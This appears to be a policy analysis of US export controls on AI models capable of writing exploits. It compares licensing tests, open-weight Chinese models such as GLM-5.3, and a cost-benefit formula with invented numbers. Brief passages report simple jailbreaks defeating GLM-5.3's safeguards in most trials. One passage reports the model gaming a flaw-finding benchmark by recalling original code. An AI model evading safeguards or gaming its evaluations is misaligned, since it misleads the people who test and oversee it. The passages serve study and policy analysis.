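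David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the June order, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* of December 2026. The plan would apply only to companies near the frontier, which weakens the charge, because a start-up with a modest model would have no new duties. But a start-up that caught up with the leaders would face costs that they had not faced while catching up, and Anthropic already has staff who do this kind of testing. The rules could therefore be too expensive for a new competitor even if safety advocates consider them too weak.

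### A public control under 0Y521

BIS could publish a threshold without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so a model might be 0D521 as software or 0E521 as technology. To use the category, BIS has to find that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that there are foreign policy reasons for control. In January 2020, BIS used it for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images.

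An entry for AI models could specify a test and a score, and cover the weights of any model that reached that score. OpenAI and Google would then face the same rule as Anthropic, and a developer could check its own model before looking for foreign customers. Domestic sales would need no permission. A 0Y521 control normally lasts a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry, so officials would have to reconsider the threshold soon after setting it.

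Under this category, whether remote use of a model is an export would remain in dispute unless Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act. A 0Y521 entry would also leave published weights outside the regulations unless BIS wrote an exception. The standard licence requirement covers every country except Canada, so BIS would need to add exceptions for allies from the start.

### One model, four tests

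Whether a model needs a licence can depend on which test the law uses, as a made-up example shows. A company trains a model using 8 × 10^25 operations. The model solves 60 per cent of a set of exploit-writing tasks with its safeguards off and 10 per cent with them on. The best open-weight model solves 55 per cent without safeguards, which is the fair score to compare because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

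The company later trains another model with the same amount of computing power. The new model solves 80 per cent of the tasks with its safeguards off and still 10 per cent with them on. By then, the best open-weight model solves 60 per cent.

| Test for requiring a licence | 60% against 55% | 80% against 60% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 training operations | No (8 × 10^25) | No (8 × 10^25) |
| At least 50% without safeguards | Yes | Yes |
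| At least 15 points above the best open-weight model | No (5 points) | Yes (20 points) |
| At least 50% as deployed, with safeguards | No (10%) | No (10%) |

The computing test misses both models, including the one that is far ahead of anything a foreign attacker can download. The absolute test catches both, although the earlier model offers an attacker only slightly more than a free download does. Only the incremental test distinguishes between them. The deployed test shows what an ordinary customer can get from the model, but using it for weights would be a mistake because the buyer could remove the safeguards.

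*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes using the amount of computing to select models for closer examination, not to define risk. This would work here only with a lower threshold, because neither model would be selected at 10^26 operations. Both would be selected at 10^25, the figure De Mooy notes in the European Union's AI Act.

The 15-point line would stop working at high scores. If the best open-weight model solved 90 per cent of the tasks, no model could be 15 points ahead of it. A ratio of odds, like the scale CAISI uses to compare models, avoids this. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80 per cent and 1.5 to 1 at 60 per cent, a ratio of 2.7. For 60 against 55 per cent, the ratio is 1.2. A law that required a licence at a ratio of 2 would therefore give the same results in the example. It would also continue to work as scores rose, because a model that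 scored 98 per cent against 90 would have a ratio of 5.4, although its lead is only 8 points.

If each model attempted 100 tasks, the 20-point lead would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true lead might be below 15. The law would need to set a minimum number of tasks and a rule for close results.

Developers would also find an incremental threshold hard to plan for. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before training finishes, whether its model will need review. But nobody can know in January how good the best open-weight model will be in June. The agency could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the open-weight score every three months and using each score until it publishes the next. Developers would still be unsure of future scores, but they would know how large a lead required a licence.

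### Separate licences for weights and access

The results suggest that a single yes-or-no decision for each model is too crude, because the risk depends on whether a foreign customer receives the weights, unrestricted access to the running model, or access with safeguards. With the 15-point threshold, the example would work out as follows.

| What the foreign customer receives | Score that counts | 60% against 55% | 80% against 60% |
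|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Without safeguards | No licence | Individual licence |
| Unrestricted access | Without safeguards | No licence | Licence for a class of vetted customers |
| Safeguarded access | With safeguards, under attack by testers | No licence | Standing permission while the safeguards hold |

The weights need the strictest treatment because nobody can withdraw them after a mistake. A cautious legislature might set a smaller margin for them than 15 points. The control would have to cover publication, or a company could avoid it by posting the weights online. Covering publication would stop American developers from openly releasing their best models while those models were ahead, and independent researchers would lose the chance to study them.

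Mythos 5 offers security teams unrestricted access. Commerce could license a class of customers, such as hospitals and power companies that prove their identity, and let any organisation that meets the criteria join. In June and July it approved lists of names instead. De Mooy calls the resulting access an "industrial policy without accountability", because nobody published the criteria for the lists. Published criteria would help, but vetting would still favour large organisations with lawyers and compliance staff over a two-person security firm in Nairobi.

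Safeguarded access, like that offered by Fable 5, could continue under a standing permission. The 10 per cent score is only as reliable as the testers' jailbreaks, and an attacker might find a better one. The law could provide for this by comparing the new score with the open-weight model's, a test the government and Anthropic did not have in June. If a new jailbreak raised the later model's score from 10 to 30 per cent, the model would still help users less than the open-weight model does, and the permission could continue while the company repaired the safeguard. If the score rose to 75 per cent, 15 points above the open-weight model's, the permission would be suspended.

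### Exceptions for allies, defenders and foreign staff

An exception for allies would let vetted organisations in listed countries use the unrestricted model without an individual licence. Location alone should not qualify a user, because an attacker can set up a company or rent a server in an allied country. Governments would also bargain for a place on the list, and it could divide allies as the Diffusion Rule's tiers divided the European Union.

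The law could include an exception for defenders, modelled on those for vulnerability disclosure and incident response in the controls on intrusion software. But an attacker can describe the same work in the same words. A provider could ask users to prove that they own or maintain the software they want to test, but this would exclude independent researchers, who find many of the flaws in other people's programs.

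Foreign employees of the developer and of approved customers should be able to work with the model without separate licences, partly because the developer may need them to repair it. An employee could steal the weights for a foreign government, but since Americans could do this too, restricting who can copy the weights, regardless of nationality, protects them better than excluding foreigners.

### Retesting, expiry and appeal

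A licence for one version of a model should not automatically cover the next. The FRONTIER Act calls for a new assessment after a "substantial modification", such as releasing weights or adding an important feature. Licensed evaluators would also have to report within seven days of deciding that new capabilities had invalidated an earlier finding. An export licence could similarly require a new test whenever a company gave the model better tools, loosened its safeguards or trained it further on security work.

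Companies that update their models every few weeks would object to the delay. Commerce could let them run a standard test themselves and require an official test only if the score rose by more than a set amount. That would save time, but Commerce would have to spot-check the results, as it would with a public screening test.

The licence requirement should also expire, for example after 90 days, unless Commerce shows that the model is still far enough ahead of the best open-weight one. In the example, the requirement for the later model would end once an open-weight model scored above 65 per cent. De Mooy wants the same approach for reviews before release, so that the developer can go ahead if the government runs out of time. But an understaffed agency could then let a dangerous model be released by missing a deadline, and a developer could gain by answering questions slowly. The clock could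 stop while the agency waited for the company's answers, though officials could then prolong a review by asking more questions.

Finally, a company that is refused a licence needs written reasons and somebody independent to appeal to. Secret evidence makes this difficult, because the company cannot answer findings it is not allowed to read. A judge could examine the classified evidence privately and give the company a summary, but the company would still have to argue without seeing all of the evidence. Speed matters as much as access to the evidence, because if an appeal took six months, an open-weight model might catch up before the ruling, and the company's product would no longer need a licence by the time it won.

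## Whether controls reduce the threat or move development abroad

A control on an American model denies foreign users its capabilities only until they can get a comparable model elsewhere. On 16 June 2026, four days after BIS ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. In late August it published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at writing exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release in April.

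GLM-5.2 must have been nearly finished by 12 June, so the order cannot have caused its release. These releases are evidence of how much time a control gains, but much weaker evidence of whether controls drive away customers, researchers or whole laboratories.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it needed the time to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register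 before using their most capable models for exploits.

The scores below come from three testers. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures on launch day, EconoTimes reported Anthropic's, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported Irregular's.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
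| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming them | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: overall score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | Anthropic | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| 100 further tasks: taking full control of how a program runs | Anthropic | 4% of trials | Mythos Preview: 6% of trials |
| Attack scenarios completed at least once | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar but not identical test |

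The gap between 50 and 56 exploits is too small to show that Mythos Preview was better. It is 1.5 percentage points, and the margin of error is about 5 points even if every attempt was independent. Mythos 5, the model in the June order, was clearly ahead of GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. UK AISI has since found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is comparable to Mythos 5, so the lead lasted less than six months.

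Neither Z.ai nor Anthropic is a neutral tester, because Z.ai had a model to promote and Anthropic has long warned that this capability would spread. Their results still agree fairly well. Z.ai's 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July.

GLM-5.3 may be worse at finding flaws than its scores suggest. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this doesn't work for a real undiscovered flaw, which is already in the version the model remembers. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so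 the problem affects scores in general more than the comparison between GLM-5.3 and its American rivals.

The difference in safeguards is much larger than the difference in ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused no requests. Better safeguards would have made little difference in the long run, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to comply.

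### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have estimated the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks and ten runs on its simulated network The Last Ones. It then looked for closed models with similar results and compared release dates. CAISI finds when American models reached the same level on its combined scale. Epoch AI does something similar with its cyber index, which Barry uses to place GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, based on 291 tasks and the time each would take a person.

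| Source | Open-weight model | Closed models at the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open models in general | – | 5.7 months |
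| CAISI, September, in EconoTimes | GLM-5.3 | American frontier | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by only two or three months, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between the dates they imply. Four months before the launch was mid-April, just after the announcement. Six or seven months before was January or February, ahead of the jump in exploit writing that had caused the alarm. Anthropic's tests fit CAISI's estimate better, at least for exploits.

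UK AISI found that the gap, which had been between six and ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed. It warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the April jump as quickly. Cyber skill may also develop differently from general ability. Epoch AI puts open-weight models an average of four months behind in general capability since January 2026, a smaller gap than it finds for cyber. The order is reversed for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which CAISI (2026) placed about eight months behind overall and UK AISI placed five months behind on narrow cyber tasks.

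A lag of a few months matters at the current rate of progress. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimates, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks about 55 per cent as long (2^(−4/4.7)), and one seven months behind about 36 per cent as long.

All of these figures are backward-looking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is the time until open models match today's best closed one. A licensing authority needs the forward-looking figure, but nobody can measure it until open models have caught up. The same analysis describes a possible bias in the backward-looking figures. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so the first model to reach a given score is more likely to be a closed one that did so by chance, which would make the gap look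 longer than it is.

Open-weight models may also lag further behind the frontier than China does, because a Chinese company might have a better model that it has not published. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of the risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. An American control delays the spread of a capability only until the first of these developers catches up.

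### Chips, training and distillation

American chip controls probably slow Chinese AI companies down. In June 2026, before GLM-5.3 was released, Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data a competitive frontier model needs (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*).

GLM-5.3, released two months after GLM-5.2, shows how a company short of chips can still improve a model's cyber capability. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the two models share the same base model and that all of the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows the initial run on large amounts of text. Z.ai says this more than doubled the earlier model's scores on exploitation benchmarks, and that cyber skill grew faster than the company expected. Post-training also uses chips, but it lets a company improve a model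 without repeating the initial run.

The model is also fairly small, with 320 billion parameters, so a computing threshold might well have missed it. Even if it used every parameter for every token, its initial training would have needed 52 trillion tokens to reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Chinese progress may also come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that, in talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models for building competitors.

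Z.ai has faced the accusation too. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that its GLM-5.2 model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the accusation is true, because a model can come to behave like another by learning from the other's answers or by training on similar tasks.

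Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the Chinese have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, limiting access to American models would delay the appearance of an equivalent.

A ban on foreign users is a poor way to stop distillation. Anthropic had already barred users in China before the June order, so anyone distilling its models there must have used intermediaries or false accounts. They could have used the same methods to evade the order.

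### What attackers can use instead

A ransomware gang that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to another model. Anthropic's own comparison found that weaker models could do everything in the report that prompted the order, and within days the gang could have run GLM-5.2 on its own computers. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

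A substitute can be useful without matching the frontier. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single difficult task holds back most of the criminal economy. He thinks an agent that helps with many tasks at once could transform it. One person might then manage several agents that break into networks and spread through them, running the agents on private computers where no provider can interfere. Denying such gangs access to Mythos 5 would accomplish very little.

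Export controls would matter more to an attacker with a difficult target. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten of Irregular's scenarios, while GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13. Even allowing for differences between the tests, the open model was a poor replacement for long, complicated attacks. But the attackers most likely to need the best model include intelligence services, which also have skilled staff and can pay for other tools.

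Attackers use closed American models when they can. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports of people using the company's models in attacks, one of them an espionage campaign. An effective control would therefore inconvenience some attackers. The evaluations cannot show whether such people have moved to GLM models since June, because they measure ability in isolated test environments. A lack of reported cases would be only weak evidence that they haven't moved. Anthropic can watch for misuse on its own servers and publish what it finds, but nobody can do that for a model that attackers run on their own hardware.

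### Customers who change supplier

The June order gave foreign companies a reason to worry about relying on American AI. The law firm HSF Kramer advised businesses to review their contracts and make contingency plans in case they suddenly lost a model they depended on. It also noted that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality. This information would let the company comply with a future order without cutting off Americans, but it would also make it easier to cut off foreign nationals.

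There are signs that Chinese suppliers gained, but the order was only one possible cause. Baptista and Chen describe Z.ai as gaining traction among Western developers. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article, says open-weight models become more attractive as the American government and American companies tighten their restrictions. It also says that GLM-5.2 offered similar abilities to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost, so a developer who switched in June might have done so for the price alone. The risk consultancy RANE made a plausible prediction that limits on American models would help Chinese rivals win foreign sales.

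Z.ai's finances are also weak evidence that American restrictions move business abroad. CAISI reports that the company was worth $7 billion when it went public and about $65 billion on 17 July. Investors may have expected the restrictions to bring it customers, but its revenue had doubled every year since 2022, long before anyone restricted an American model, and reached only $105 million in 2025.

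Comparing foreign and American customers' spending before and after June would provide better evidence. Both groups lost Fable 5 for 18 days, so an outage alone should have affected them similarly. If foreign customers then moved away from Anthropic faster than American ones did, the likely reason would be fear of another order.

Open weights especially suit a customer with this fear. A Norwegian hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep using it whatever the American or Chinese government decides. If it used a Chinese model through an API, its access would depend on the Chinese government instead of the American one. The hospital might also choose a different American company, since the order named only Anthropic's models. Midway through the 18 days, Axios reported that OpenAI had made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and that the model outperformed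 Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

Allied governments have been testing the Chinese models themselves. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). It found that the model was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor. These governments are reacting more to the spread of open-weight models than to American export policy, but their testing means that Japan and the UK will not depend entirely on the United States to learn what those models can do.

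### Staff and laboratories

Rozenshtein's warning about recruiting foreign talent could hardly be tested in 18 days, because people decide whether to emigrate over months or years. Visas, pay and family also affect their decisions. Evidence for the warning would be a change among foreign researchers but not among their American colleagues at the same companies, such as more resignations or more refused job offers.

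This is also the easiest drawback to avoid, because controls can exempt foreign employees, as the Diffusion Rule and Lutnick's second letter did. Researchers may still remember that the first letter locked colleagues out of their own work without warning.

A whole AI laboratory would find it much harder to move abroad than the encryption and spyware firms did. Those firms needed a few skilled people and some ordinary computers, while an AI laboratory needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, and American rules control where many of those can go. The laboratory would also have to move its models, and under the June letter, sending the weights of Mythos 5 to a new headquarters in London would have required a licence. Training a replacement in London would take a great deal of money and time, and the staff could not freely take controlled technology with them.

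The United States could still regulate the company if it were based in London. A later rule could cover weights trained abroad on controlled American chips, as the Diffusion Rule did. The United States could also penalize a laboratory through its American customers, investors and suppliers.

Access to money probably does less than access to chips to keep laboratories in the United States, since Z.ai's market value shows that investors will back a laboratory elsewhere. Relocation is therefore more likely to be gradual. An American company might open its next research office in another country, or a foreign customer might pay Z.ai instead of Anthropic and help fund the next GLM model. Neither would look like a laboratory moving, and both would be very hard to attribute to a particular order.

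### A calculation with invented numbers

Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on how these effects compare. A simple formula makes the trade-off explicit:

net benefit = L × (a × d − b) − R

*L* is the number of months until an equivalent model appears elsewhere, *a* is the harm that releasing the model would add each month, and *d* is the share of attackers whom the control keeps from getting it. Some defenders lose the model too, and *b* is the defensive benefit lost each month as a result. *R* is the one-off harm from customers, staff and development moving abroad. Suppose *d* is 0.4 and, in made-up units of harm, *a* is 10, *b* is 3 and *R* is 8.

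Each month of control then prevents 4 units of harm but reduces defence by 3 units. The net gain is 1 unit a month, so it takes eight months to make up for R.

| Months until an equivalent appears | b = 1 | b = 3 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4 | −4 | −12 |
| 6 | +10 | −2 | −14 |
| 12 | +28 | +4 | −20 |

When b is 3, a control does net harm if the delay is six months and net good if it is twelve. Delays equal to the measured gaps of four to seven months would all do net harm. When b is 5, a delay of any length does net harm, and longer delays do more, because each month harms defenders more than it reduces the harm from attacks.

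The column for b = 1, which might represent a control with a good exception for defenders, shows a gain even at four months. In this example, letting defenders keep the model helps far more than extending the lead by two months. A government can write such an exception, but it has little power over how fast Z.ai works.

The result is just as sensitive to d, which nobody has measured. With b again at 3, the control breaks even at four months if it denies half of attackers instead of 40 per cent, and never breaks even if it denies 30 per cent. The right value of d depends on whom the government is trying to stop, because criminal gangs have much better substitutes than attackers attempting a complicated attack on a hardened network.

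The formula is also a simplification, because a control can itself lengthen L by hindering distillation or shorten it by sending revenue to foreign competitors. Benefits accrue only while the control is in force, so the 18 days of the June order would count as 0.6 months, however long the technical lead lasted. With b at 3, the order would have gained 0.6 units, before subtracting anything for relocation. A short order presumably drives away fewer people than a long one, but customers may care more about whether there will be another order than about how long the last one lasted.

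### Whether defenders can use a few months

The argument for delaying attackers' access to a model is that vulnerabilities repaired in the meantime stay repaired. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. Suppose one of these was in a web server that a million sites use. Once the developers fix the flaw and the sites install the update, an attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 in August cannot use it against them. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers and defenders would have started looking for that flaw on the same day.

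Defenders had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. UK AISI calls such a period "preparation time". Such a period recurs with each generation of models, so defenders who always have the better model can keep finding flaws before attackers' tools can.

The first objection is that finding a flaw does not fix it. Somebody has to check each of those 10,000 reports, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and persuade the people who run the software to install it. Five months is ample for a phone, which may update itself overnight, but probably makes no difference to a hospital scanner, which may run for years on software that its owner is not allowed to change.

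Repairs can also help attackers, because a patch shows where the flaw was. On ExploitBench, where the model starts with the patch, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12 per cent of attempts. Those successes may have been concentrated on a few easy flaws, so repeated attempts would not necessarily produce an exploit for every flaw. Still, from late August an attacker could work through the patches that defenders had published since April and attack anyone who had not installed them. The more flaws Glasswing members had repaired, the more patches an attacker had to work from.

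Some of the preparation might have happened anyway. Axios pointed out in June that researchers could already find, without such models, many of the flaws that Mythos was finding, and the security company Aisle said its own agents outperformed Mythos in several tests. If these claims are right, defenders lose less when they cannot use the best model, but a head start with it is also less useful.

A few months probably help, mainly for browsers, phones, cloud services and other software that updates quickly. They help only if defenders have the model while attackers do not, which was not the case with Mythos 5 during the first two weeks of the June order.
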